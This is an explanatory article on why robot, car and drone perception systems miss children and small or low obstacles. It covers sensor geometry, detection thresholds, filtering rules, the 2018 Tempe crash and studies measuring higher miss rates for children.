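# Why Robots, Driverless Cars and Drones Miss Children, Small Objects and Objects Near the Ground

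## How a robot detects an obstacle and the ways it can miss one

Obstacle detection turns sensor readings into a list of things a machine must not hit. Delivery robots, driverless cars and drones all depend on it, and all of them sometimes fail to report an object that is there. Engineers call this a *miss*, or false negative. The objects that cause most concern are small objects, objects close to the ground, and children, who can be both. The possible causes range from geometry to the pictures used to train the software.

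A driverless car turning into a driveway may have to brake for a toddler crouching on the pavement it is crossing. Detecting the child and braking takes a series of steps by hardware and programs, and the car can miss the child at any of them.

### From the sensor to the brakes

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes a layout that driverless cars, ground robots and drones share. Perception identifies what surrounds the machine, localization estimates where the machine is, planning chooses a path, and control operates the motors and brakes. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, divides perception further into detection, tracking and prediction, which widely used driving platforms such as Autoware and Apollo keep in separate modules. Ground robots and drones often use fewer of these steps and simply steer around unexpected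 obstacles as they appear. Some newer designs merge several modules into one network, which makes it harder to tell which step failed.

The chain begins with four kinds of sensor:

- A camera records the light that objects reflect or give off. The picture is rich in detail but contains no direct measurement of distance.
- Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives a distance for each pulse. The result is a cloud of points in three dimensions.
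- Radar does something similar with radio waves, at coarser resolution. From the change in frequency of the echo it also measures speed towards or away from the sensor, and *RaMOD* (2026), a study of radar for cars, notes that it keeps working in poor light and bad weather.
- An ultrasonic sensor times echoes of sound. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) rates such sensors as cheap and robust at close quarters, but short in range and poor at telling what an object is.

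A test car that Uber ran in Arizona in 2018 carried one lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars that could reach 180 metres in a narrow beam, eleven cameras, and twelve ultrasonic sensors with a range of 5 metres, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The ultrasonic sensors were mainly for lane changes, and for finding kerbs and pedestrians when the car parked or picked up passengers.

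These sensors record the toddler as a patch of pixels, a cluster of lidar points and perhaps a faint radar echo. A *detector*, usually a trained neural network, searches the data and draws a *bounding box* (a rectangle in an image or a block in three dimensions) around each object it finds. It gives each box a label, such as "person", and a confidence score. The detector learned to do this from examples in which people had already marked the objects. Those human labels are called the *ground truth*, and testers also use them to check the detector's output.

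Most vehicles then combine readings from several sensors, which is called *sensor fusion*. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) explains that designers can merge the raw data, the intermediate features that a network extracts, or the finished decisions. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses the last method. Its cameras, lidars and radars each produce their own detections, and the system then combines them. If the camera's detector misses the toddler, the lidar's detector may still succeed. Whether that helps depends on how much weight the fusion step gives each detector.

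The *tracker* then links detections over time, so that the child in this frame and the child in the last one count as one object with a position and a speed. It can also keep track of an object through a short gap in detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped car, with a tracker that drops an object only after nine missed detections in a row. By the paper's calculation, five more consecutive misses lead to a collision. Because a single missed frame does no harm in this case and a crash takes fourteen in a row, a miss rate measured on single photographs is a poor predictor of the accident rate.

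At the end of the chain the *planner* takes the tracked objects and their predicted paths and decides whether to brake or steer.

### Six ways to miss an object

The toddler may be out of view, hidden behind a parked van (engineers call this *occlusion*) or in the blind area close to the bumper, below the lower edge of the camera's picture. Better software cannot detect a child that no sensor recorded, although a tracker that found the child a moment earlier can keep track of the child's position for a while.

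A child in plain view may still *return too little signal*. At a distance, a crouching toddler covers few pixels and is hit by few laser pulses, and darkness or dull clothing can weaken the signal further. How fast the signal shrinks with distance can be calculated, and depends on the sensor and the object's size.

A detector can also miss a child whom a person looking at the same picture would see at once. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) examined two well-known detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to find out where inside them an object gets lost. Both detectors first propose regions of the picture that might contain an object. They then adjust the edges of each region and score it for every possible class, including "background", which covers everything the detector is not supposed to find. Finally, where several regions overlap, they keep the one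 with the highest confidence score and delete the others as duplicates.

Any of these steps can make the detector miss the toddler. It may have no proposal that fits the child. This is more likely in Faster R-CNN, which keeps 1,000 proposals for a picture of 640 by 480 pixels, than in RetinaNet, which scores 163,206 boxes. The adjustment can move a good box off its target. The classifier can score every box around the child as background. Removing duplicates can delete a well-placed box because a badly placed one scored higher. Errors that looked like poor box placement came mostly from the classifier. Miller and colleagues also found that the reasons for misses on standard image collections differed a good deal from the reasons on pictures taken by robots, so a detector's record on standard collections is a doubtful guide to how it will fail in a dark or dusty place.

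In the fourth kind of failure, the sensor or detector picked up the child, but a filter *discarded the detection as ground, clutter or noise*. Filters run at several stages, some of them before the neural network. *HALO* (2025), which describes the safety architecture of a driverless racing car, lists seven steps in the car's perception module, including ground detection, thinning of the lidar points, a polygon filter and a filter on the radar readings. *Ground removal* deletes lidar points that belong to the street, because most points that strike a street do, and a car that treated them as obstacles would never move. But if the program sets the boundary between road and object slightly too high, it also deletes part of a crouching child and all of a kerb stone.

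An object can also come through all of this and be *misclassified or given the wrong response*. The Uber test car is the best-documented case. On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was still more than 100 metres away, and the system tracked her until the end. Yet it "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path", in the words of NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The classification went from vehicle to unknown object and back several times, and then to bicycle. With each change the software discarded the history of her movement and started afresh. An object without a history had no measured direction of travel, so the system repeatedly predicted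 that she would stay where she was, or that she would travel along the next lane. Only 1.2 seconds before impact did it place her squarely in the car's path. The system reported no sensor fault during the trip. (The NTSB gave as the probable cause the failure of the human operator, who was looking at a phone, to watch the road.)

Last, the system may detect an object correctly but too late. A child may have just stepped out from behind a van, or the detector may have needed several frames to confirm the detection. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a short gap in detection by making the vehicle ahead disappear from a car's perception and then reappear. After gaps longer than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated the returning vehicle as new, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. In the motorway simulations,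 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels five metres in 0.6 seconds, which can determine whether it hits a child on a driveway.

Accidents often combine several of these failures. The Tempe car responded wrongly for four seconds, and by the time it reached the right answer, it was too late to stop.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

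The opposite of a miss is a *false alarm*, or false positive, which is a report of an object that is not there. The *miss rate* is the number of misses divided by the number of objects the system should have found. If a set of street pictures contains 200 children and the detector finds 170, the miss rate is 30 out of 200, or 15 percent. Every machine's miss rate varies. *CODEI* (2025), a method for choosing a robot's sensors and software together, treats the rate as varying with the class of object, its appearance and the surroundings. A machine with a low average miss rate can still have a high one for toddlers.

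To count misses, testers must first define what counts as finding an object. The usual measure is the *overlap score*, also known as intersection over union or IoU, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the ground-truth box, divided by the total area they cover. A common pass mark is 0.5. Suppose the ground-truth box around the toddler is 40 pixels wide and 60 high, or 2,400 pixels, and the detector draws a box around the head and shoulders only, 40 by 25. The boxes share 1,000 pixels and together cover 2,400, so the score is 0.42 and the test records a miss, although a car with that detector might well have braked. Miller and colleagues also count a wrong label as a miss, so by their definition the Tempe system missed the pedestrian while it was tracking her. A detection can also pass the overlap test and still be dangerous. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception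 errors to vehicle failures, puts some errors of distance and speed in the same class as misses, because they also make a dangerous scene look safe.

The designer has one simple control over detection, the *confidence threshold*. The system discards any possible detection that scores below it.

| Confidence threshold | People found | Misses | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 2 |
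| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 96 | 4 | 4% | 60 |

Suppose a detector gives a crouching toddler a score of 0.4 for being a person, because a hunched shape near the ground looks partly like a bag. The system misses the child if its threshold is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 lets it detect the child, but it also mistakes many bags and shadows for people. This change finds six more people but adds fifty false alarms.

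False alarms are a bigger problem on the road than the table suggests, because nearly all driving is past things that call for no braking. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 in an hour. One false alarm in every thousand pictures would then mean 36 an hour, and a car that braked hard for each would be unbearable to ride in and dangerous to follow. Designers can require the same detection in several pictures in a row before the car reacts. This removes many false alarms, but the delay means that some real objects are detected too late.

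Uber's engineers made this kind of trade-off in the planner. When the Tempe car's software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. In the Tempe crash, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, leaving about 0.2 seconds to brake.

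Regulators face the same trade-off. A US standard will require new cars to brake by themselves for vehicles and pedestrians. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a summary by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists tests with adults and children crossing the car's path, and one with a flat steel plate in its path to check for false activation. The car therefore has to ignore the plate but stop for another object on the road that may be only slightly taller. In a notice of November 24, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031 and asked for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

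Testing also draws more attention to false alarms than to missed objects. *Failing to Learn* (2017) pointed out that test drivers easily notice false alarms because the car stops or swerves for objects that aren't there. If the car fails to detect a toddler who stays on the pavement, it drives past as normal, and the miss goes unreported unless someone checks the recordings.

### Jamming, spoofing and painted patterns

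The failures described so far can happen when the sensors work properly and nobody intends harm, but an attacker can also interfere with the sensors. *Jamming* swamps a sensor with energy so that it cannot receive its real signal. For instance, an attacker can saturate a car's radar with strong radio signals so that it loses the echo from the object ahead. *Spoofing* feeds a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. Zhang and colleagues describe spoofing a lidar by firing laser pulses that match the wavelength and timing of its own, which adds points to the point cloud where there is no object. An attacker can also spoof satellite positioning (GNSS, of which GPS is one system). Forged satellite signals give the receiver a wrong position and can send a vehicle off its route or off the road, even though its cameras and lidar are working perfectly.

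Lidar spoofing can create phantom obstacles, and it can also hide real ones, because false pulses can overwrite or mask the true returns. The planner then receives no report of the obstacle, just as in an ordinary miss. Telling the two apart requires checking the sensor data for the traces that interference leaves.

Someone can paint, print or project a pattern, such as a sticker, that makes a camera-based detector mislabel an object or fail to mark it at all. The camera records the pattern accurately and the error arises afterwards, in the detector, so a check of the camera would find nothing wrong. In terms of the six failures, the detector does not respond or misclassifies, but here someone has caused the failure deliberately. Zhang and colleagues list such patches among sensor attacks, which is reasonable for security, but diagnosis needs to distinguish them from sensor faults.

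## What geometry and sensor physics predict for small and low objects

A child, a kerb stone or a cable can be too small, too low or too near for a sensor to detect, even when nobody interferes with the sensor and the detector was trained perfectly. Trigonometry and basic physics give the distances at which this happens.

### Pixels on a camera

The image of an object shrinks in proportion to its distance:

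pixel height = focal length in pixels × object height ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels is the focal length of the lens divided by the height of one pixel on the chip, and it measures how strongly the camera magnifies. For a picture 1,280 pixels wide that spans 65 degrees it is about 1,000, which gives these heights in pixels:

| Object | 10 m | 25 m | 50 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 1.75 m | 175 | 70 | 35 | 17.5 |
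| Child, 1 m | 100 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Box, 15 cm | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

A detector that needs a fixed number of pixels finds the child at 57 percent of the distance at which it finds the adult. If it needs 30 pixels, it finds the adult at 58 metres and the child only at 33. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers the 25 metres between those points in 1.8 seconds. This handicap comes from height alone, so it would remain even if the training pictures showed as many children as adults.

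Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, made the same calculation for 4,000 pairs of thermal and ordinary street pictures, taken around Grenoble with thermal cameras from the French maker LYNRED. At 50 metres, a 1-metre child is 16.5 pixels tall on one of their two thermal cameras, and a 1.75-metre adult is 28.8. On the other camera, the figures are 23.3 and 40.8, because its 480 rows of pixels fit on a smaller chip. For an older collection from the company FLIR, the paper gives 11.9 pixels for the child and 26.8 for the adult. The child's figure looks like a mistake, since scaling the adult's figure down to a height of 1 metre gives 15.3.

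The 50-metre distance is the paper's own reading of the proposed US rule on automatic braking. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 50 metres to stop if the brakes act at once. Half a second of delay adds 14 metres, and at 64 metres the child is only 13 pixels tall on the first camera. At 82 metres, the child's height on that camera falls to 10 pixels. The collection leaves out every box less than 10 pixels high, so tests on it record no misses of such children beyond that distance.

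Having more pixels on an object helps a camera detect it only if the object stands out from its background. A thermal camera shows less contrast between a person and the background as the air approaches body temperature, and an ordinary camera shows little contrast between a grey coat and a grey road.

The detector makes the picture coarser still. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen, 2026) describes how YOLOv8, a widely used family of detectors, divides a picture into a grid and predicts boxes and classes for each cell. Each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels in the finest standard grid (a *stride* of 8), and 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 in the coarser grids. The 15 cm box at 50 metres, 3 pixels high and perhaps as wide, fills 9 of the 64 pixels in a fine cell, or 14 percent, and the rest is road. The child spans two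 and a half fine cells from head to foot, but less than one of the coarsest.

An object smaller than a cell leaves some trace, because the network's early layers work at full resolution. But its outline is mostly lost, and the network has to distinguish it from a stain or a shadow using a few numbers that describe the object and the road together. To save computing time, many systems also shrink the image before it enters the network. Reducing the image's width from 1,280 pixels to 640 cuts the child at 50 metres from 20 pixels to 10.

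### Why a small box fails the overlap test

Small objects are also at a disadvantage in the scoring. Suppose the ground-truth box is 8 by 8 pixels and the detector draws a box of the right size, but 2 pixels too far right and 2 too low. The boxes share 6 × 6 = 36 pixels and together cover 64 + 64 − 36 = 92, so the overlap score is 36/92 = 0.39. This is below the required 0.5 and counts as a miss. With an 80 by 80 box and the same error, the boxes share 6,084 of 6,716 pixels, and the score is 0.91. To reach 0.5, the small box can be off by at most about 1.5 pixels in each direction, and the large one by almost 15.

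At 50 metres, 2 pixels on the 1,000-pixel camera correspond to 10 centimetres. No planner would brake differently for that, so part of the high miss rate in tests on tiny objects comes from the pass mark. The error still harms training, however. Many detectors learn from candidate boxes that the training program labels "object" or "background" by their overlap with the ground truth. *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (2021) points out that a slight shift changes a candidate's label when the object is tiny, so nearly identical parts of the image get opposite labels and the detector gets too few good examples. The paper proposes treating each box as a blurred spot and measuring the distance between the spots. For two boxes of equal size, that distance depends only on how far apart their centres are, so a small box is penalised no more than a large one for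 a 2-pixel error.

### Gaps between lidar beams

Lidar measures distance well, but only along separate beams, which spread apart as they travel. The vertical gap between two neighbouring beams is roughly the distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle between them. With beams 0.4 degrees apart, the gap at 30 metres is 21 centimetres. At that distance, one beam hits a 15 cm tall object about seven times in ten, depending on its position, and otherwise they all miss. At least one beam is certain to hit the object only within about 21 metres, and at least two only within about 11.

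Beam spacing varies widely between lidar models. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, mounted four models in turn on the same roadside bracket and measured their beam angles. Neighbouring beams were 1.98 degrees apart on the 16-beam model and 0.99 degrees apart on the 32-beam model, which makes gaps of 104 and 52 centimetres at 30 metres. At that distance, a 1 metre tall child could fit between two beams of the 16-beam model, the cheapest of the four. On the 80-beam and 128-beam models, the median spacing was 0.1 degrees, or 5 centimetres at 30 metres, although both had gaps of more than 5 degrees between some beams.

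A lidar's total number of beams is a poor guide to how many will hit a small or low object. The 128-beam model points 77 beams below the horizon, as many as the 80-beam model, and most of its extra beams pass above anything on the road. Cui and colleagues therefore count only the beams within the angle an object fills. For a car at 20, 40 and 80 metres, the 80-beam lidar had 43, 21 and 10 beams within that angle. If its 80 beams had been evenly spaced, the counts would have been 14, 7 and 4.

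Shape matters as well as height. A bicycle at about 20 metres returned roughly as many points as a car at 40. Darkness hardly mattered: day and night counts for the same vehicle at the same place typically differed by less than 4 percent. A lidar can therefore make up for a camera at night, but it has the same difficulty with small objects. (The benchmark drops any frame with fewer than 40 points on the target, so like the Grenoble pictures it leaves out the hardest cases.)

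Software can detect a small obstacle from a single lidar beam. *LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation* (2020) describes a program that follows each ring of lidar points along the road and checks for a sudden jump in distance. When the current scan misses an obstacle, the program uses a template of it from earlier scans. The program detected an obstacle 15 centimetres high from about 50 metres away.

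### Ground removal

Most lidar programs must first remove the road from their data, and a low object has little height to distinguish it from the road. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which obstacles remain after this step in one program, Depth Clustering. In each vertical column of lidar points, the program treats the lowest point as ground, then works upward, computing the slope of the line from each point to the next. Where the slope changes by more than a set angle, 10 degrees in their tests, the program marks that point and every point above it as obstacle.

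It follows that an upright object is safe from deletion if two beams strike it, because the line between the two points is vertical. If only one beam strikes it, everything depends on the slope from the last ground point up to the point on the object. The height at which a beam strikes is

height = sensor height − distance × tan(downward angle of the beam)

Their sensor is 2.184 metres above the ground, with beams 0.4 degrees apart. If a beam hits an object 30 metres away at a height of 10 centimetres, the beam below it hits the road 1.4 metres in front of the object. The slope between those two points is 4 degrees, so the program deletes the higher point as road. For the slope to pass the 10-degree threshold, the beam has to hit the object nearly 15 centimetres up. A 15 cm box, which a beam hit seven times in ten, is therefore still detected after ground removal only if the beam hits its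 top edge.

Using the actual beam angles of a lidar from Waymo, the US robotaxi company, Bansal and colleagues found that the program was certain to detect any obstacle at least half a metre tall out to 75 metres. That guarantee covers a standing child, but not a kerb stone or a person lying down. They also ran the program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo cars. It detected 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. After checking the other 163 by hand, they attributed them all to oversized ground-truth boxes or to one vehicle split into two detections, and so counted no real misses. These figures exclude 5,194 obstacles closer than 6.7 metres, where this lidar has no view of the ground.

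Other programs use a height cut-off. The documentation for one such filter, the Autoware Foundation's *autoware_ground_segmentation_cuda*, gives a default of 20 cm above the estimated ground and slope limits of 10 and 13 degrees. The height rule alone would classify a 15 cm box as road, along with most kerbs and the arms and legs of a person lying down. The slope limits can help detect a kerb close to the car, where neighbouring points are centimetres apart. At 30 metres, successive beams from a roof lidar land about 3 metres apart on the road, so the slope between them is of little use for detecting low objects.

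Lowering the cut-off to 5 centimetres can make the car brake for the road itself. If the road ahead rises 1 degree more steeply than the program assumes, its surface is 5 centimetres above the assumed ground after 3 metres. With a cut-off of 20 centimetres, the same error does no harm for the first 11 metres. Filters reduce the problem by re-estimating the slope as they work outwards (Autoware's uses the previous four patches of ground), but potholes, ramps and inaccuracies of a few centimetres in the lidar's readings still cause errors. The method in *GSeg3D* (Lodhi and Hertzberg, 2026) was designed for safety-critical use, yet it allows a tolerance of 12.5 centimetres around the local ground surface and slopes of up to 30 degrees.

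Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026) encountered this trade-off with a large dump truck in *Autoware in Construction*. On rough ground, Autoware's standard filter classified uneven soil as obstacles with one set of thresholds and rocks as ground with another. In the one scene they show, the filter also misclassified parts of a mannequin, a vehicle and some vegetation, while GSeg3D correctly separated all of them from the ground. One scene is not enough to establish how often either method fails.

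A different approach drops the fixed height and lets the ground region spread from each patch to any neighbour that is flat and at a similar level. According to *GHySSeg* (2026), this produces false "skirts" where a scan line crosses a pole or the side of a car, because the region spreads onto the object and includes its lowest part as road. The paper states that no threshold for flatness or height removes the skirts without also rejecting real kerbs and ramps. Its method adds extra checks, one of which removes from the region any patch that rises more than a small margin above the lowest ground nearby. Losing a skirt matters little for a car, because the rest of the car remains, but a kerb stone may be no taller than the skirt and so could be lost entirely.

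### Blind zones close to the vehicle

So far distance has been the enemy, but a low object can also be too close. Every camera and lidar has a steepest downward angle, and whatever lies below that line is out of view. An object comes into view at

distance = (sensor height − object height) ÷ tan(steepest downward angle)

A sensor 1.8 metres up that looks down at most 15 degrees can't see the ground closer than 6.7 metres. The top of a 15 cm box comes into view at 6.2 metres, the head of a crouching toddler half a metre high at 4.9 metres, and the head of a 1 metre child at 3.0 metres. If the child is any closer, the sensor can't see any part of them.

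Raising a lidar enlarges the blind zone around it in proportion to its height. Cui and colleagues calculate that their 128-beam lidar, whose lowest beam points almost 25 degrees below horizontal, cannot detect the ground within 3.2 metres when mounted 1.5 metres high, or within 5.4 metres when mounted 2.5 metres high. But a higher lidar can also scan over parked cars. When they raised the sensor, the strip of road behind a car with no lidar points shrank from 10 metres to 4.6.

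The usual solution is to add a second sensor lower down. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) added a lidar low on the front of their research car because the roof lidar can miss objects right in front of the car. The low lidar has its own computer and can apply the brakes by itself.

Many sensors also have a minimum range, whatever height they are mounted at. *TOPGN* (2024), a study of ground robots, notes that lidars have a circular blind spot and can miss obstacles closer than 1.5 metres. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes a vehicle that drives and flies, whose lidar could not measure anything nearer than about 50 centimetres. When an obstacle came closer than that, the collision-avoidance program treated the path as free. To avoid this error, the program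 would have needed to remember the obstacle or treat a missing reading as a warning.

### Radar and ultrasound

Conventional car radars have their antennas in a horizontal row. *RadarXFormer* (2026) explains that such a radar measures distance, speed and sideways direction, but not height. A manhole cover, a stopped car and an overhead road sign can therefore produce much the same reading, that of a stationary object 60 metres straight ahead.

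Because so many harmless things produce such echoes, designers have often had the software ignore or discount stationary objects, which are easy to identify because those ahead all approach at the car's own speed. This filter removes signs and bridges, but it also removes a box on the road or a child standing still. It may also remove a running child, because radar measures only speed towards or away from the sensor. When a child crosses directly in front of the car at 3 metres a second, none of that speed is along the radar's line of sight at that moment, so the radar measures the same closing speed as it would for a lamp post in the same place.

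Newer *4D radars* add a vertical row of antennas to measure height as well. *RadarGaussianDet3D* (2025) reports that their resolution is still far below that of lidar and that their data are sparse and noisy. If a radar could separate two echoes only when they were at least 1 degree apart vertically, they would have to be 87 centimetres apart at a distance of 50 metres. The radar would therefore merge a kerb stone with the road and a small child with the kerb.

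Small objects also return weak echoes. The energy a radar receives from an object falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance makes the echo sixteen times weaker. The echo's strength also depends on the object's material, shape and pose, and on the angle at which the waves arrive, according to *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026). A child may therefore return a weaker echo than a metal can. Software then keeps only the peaks that rise above the background, and it can easily miss a weak echo next to a strong one.

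Ultrasonic sensors cover part of the blind zone at the bumper. Each sends out a cone of sound and measures the distance to the nearest object that returns a strong echo, but not where in the cone that object is. A cone 60 degrees wide is 2.3 metres across at a distance of 2 metres, so the same reading may come from a toddler in front of the car or a wall beside the toddler. Thick clothing absorbs sound, and a slanted surface reflects it away from the sensor.

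The cone also has a lower edge. If a bumper sensor is 50 centimetres above the ground and its sound spreads 15 degrees downwards, a box 15 centimetres tall is below the cone once it is nearer than 1.3 metres. The sensor may detect the box at 2 metres but miss it at 1 metre, just before the car hits it. With a range of 5 metres, as on Uber's test car, ultrasound is useful mainly at parking speed, because a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour needs nearly all of that distance to brake.

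### Rules about size, time and place

Filters meant to remove noise may also delete a real object, even if the sensor detected it and it survived ground removal. Raindrops, dust and stray reflections produce small, short-lived clusters of points, so the filters discard clusters below a minimum size or duration. *Towards Full Automated Drive in Urban Environments* (2017) describes a demonstration car that accepted a lidar cluster only if its area and height exceeded set minimums and it had appeared often enough in recent scans.

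Berntzen and colleagues give the settings for a small indoor robot that they tested in simulation. The robot's depth camera registers a patch as an obstacle if its depth differs from the expected floor depth by more than 5 centimetres plus an allowance for noise. The patch must also be at least 3 centimetres wide and 3 high, cover at least 140 pixels, and last for two frames in a row. A board 2 centimetres thick is too low to count at any distance. A 3 centimetre cube meets the size requirement, but it covers 140 pixels only within about 1.5 metres, and the robot is meant to start avoiding obstacles at 1.4 metres. A 10 centimetre cube covers enough pixels within about 5 metres. (The paper gives the focal length as 617 pixels, but its formula yields 577. The difference changes these distances little.) The robot also runs a YOLOv8 detector, which may find an object that these rules reject if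 the object belongs to a class the detector was trained on.

Requiring two frames delays this robot by only a twentieth of a second, since it takes twenty frames a second. The car of Pan and colleagues scans ten times a second, and its monitor requires two or three scans in a row, depending on the type of evidence, before it brakes. Waiting for three scans takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 kilometres an hour travels 1.7 metres. The monitor brakes without waiting only if an object is already close and blocks enough of the path, which is more likely with wide objects. It also ignores clusters below a minimum size, which is larger for those that seem to float above the ground.

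Both kinds of rule are harder to satisfy when the beams are sparse. For example, a car might travel at 30 kilometres an hour with a lidar 1.8 metres up, ten scans a second and beams 0.4 degrees apart. When the car is about 30 metres from a 15-centimetre box, the point where a beam hits the box climbs 5 centimetres with each scan. The beam hits the box for about three scans, then passes over the top, and the box disappears for at least one scan before the next beam reaches it. A rule that requires detections in two consecutive scans accepts the box, but a rule that requires four rejects it, because each blank scan resets the count to zero.

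Programs also discard whatever lies outside a set area, called a mask, and a badly shaped mask can hide an object completely. Pan and colleagues simulated a car driving towards a cylinder 60 centimetres high, about the size of a crouching child, at the outer edge of the car's path. They tested three masks with the same lidar and cylinder. A simple mask that followed only the track of the car's two rear corners missed the cylinder in 58 percent of the runs, mostly on tight bends, where the front of the car swings wider than the rear. A slanted rectangular mask always detected the cylinder, but in 36 percent of the runs it did so too late to prevent a collision. A mask that followed the whole body of the car had no misses and no collisions.

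### Wires and low flight

Drones have all these problems and must also detect thin wires, which cars seldom meet. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a wire 1 centimetre thick is one pixel wide at 10 metres and half a pixel wide at 20. After downsampling by 8, the wire at 20 metres is only a sixteenth of a cell wide. Its length helps, because it crosses many cells and a network can learn to look for long faint lines, but there may be little contrast against trees or a bright sky. A pair of cameras mounted side by side computes distance from how far a point shifts between the two images. Points along a plain horizontal wire look alike, so the shift can't be determined.

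Most lidar beams pass above or below a wire. Under a rule given by Bansal and colleagues, a beam is certain to hit an object only if the object's width is at least its distance multiplied by the angle between neighbouring measurements, in radians. Their lidar measures every 0.136 degrees as it turns, so a beam is certain to hit a vertical cable 1 centimetre thick only within 4.2 metres. For a horizontal wire of the same thickness, the relevant angle is the 0.4 degrees between beams vertically, which reduces the distance to 1.4 metres. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers that in about a seventh of a second.

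Flying low also changes what a camera records. From 30 metres straight above, a 1 metre child is a patch of head and shoulders perhaps 10 pixels across. From a height of 3 metres and a distance of 20 metres, the same child is an upright figure 49 pixels tall. The figure is larger, but a detector trained on views from above has learned a different shape. Flying low also compresses the ground in the picture. With a level camera 10 metres up, points on the ground 20 and 30 metres ahead are about 167 pixels apart, but at 1 metre up they are only 17 pixels apart. From the lower height, a box on the ground overlaps whatever is behind it, and its flat top, easy to see from above, is barely visible.

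### From limits to miss rates

These calculations can't give a miss rate without data on how often children appear at 5 metres and at 50, in what light and posture, and how much of them parked cars hide. A detector can also do better than the simple geometry predicts, as the 2020 program did by using earlier scans, or do much worse and miss a child who is 100 pixels tall and in plain view. Measuring how often detectors miss children requires tests on labelled pictures, and measuring how often whole robots and drones fail requires physical trials.

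## Tests of whether pedestrian detectors miss children more often

At least three research groups have compared how often pedestrian detectors miss children and adults, and all three found that the detectors miss children more often. The groups disagree about why. A child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, few children appear in the pictures used to train detectors, and children crouch, run and bend more than adults do. Sharper cameras would help most if size is the main cause, but developers need more pictures of children if the problem is the training pictures.

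### Eight detectors on street pictures

The most detailed comparison comes from Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, who ran eight detectors on 8,311 street pictures from European and American collections. The pictures came with boxes around the pedestrians but without their ages. Two people therefore labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult by appearance, working independently, and a third helped to settle disagreements. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children. The pass mark was the usual overlap score of 0.5. (A child whom nobody had boxed in the first place could not count as a miss.)

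On average, the detectors missed 23.75 percent of the adults and 43.89 percent of the children.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Adults missed at night | Children missed at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 7.3% | 33.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 6.8% | 33.8% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 17.8% | 54.9% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 19.0% | 62.0% |
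| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 49.7% | 69.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 63.4% | 76.1% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 65.1% | 83.1% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 72.6% | 93.0% |

Faster R-CNN missed the fewest children, 154 of 591, and PRNet missed the most, 362. With 591 children, chance could shift a miss rate by about 4 percentage points either way, far less than the gaps of 13 to 30 points in the table. The gap also appeared in all four sets of pictures.

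The ranking of the detectors is less reliable, because Li and colleagues did not count false alarms, and a detector that reports many doubtful boxes will miss fewer people. This may explain why the first four detectors in the table are general-purpose and the last four were designed for pedestrians, when one would expect the opposite order. The comparison between children and adults does not have this problem, because each detector had the same settings for both. The detectors with the fewest misses had the largest relative gap between children and adults. Faster R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults, and PRNet only 1.4 times as often.

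At night, the detectors missed an average of 37.7 percent of adults and 63.2 percent of children, up from 18.8 and 41.3 percent by day. Li and colleagues conclude that darkness makes the bias worse, since the gap grew from 22 points to 25. However, the night rate for children is based on only 71 children, so the extra 3 points amount to about two children per detector. The ratio of the child miss rate to the adult miss rate also fell, from 2.2 to 1.7. A safer conclusion is that detectors miss both groups much more often at night. PRNet missed 66 of the 71 children. The evidence on rain is weaker still. Three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer showed a statistically significant age gap in rain, but the rainy pictures contained just 20 children.

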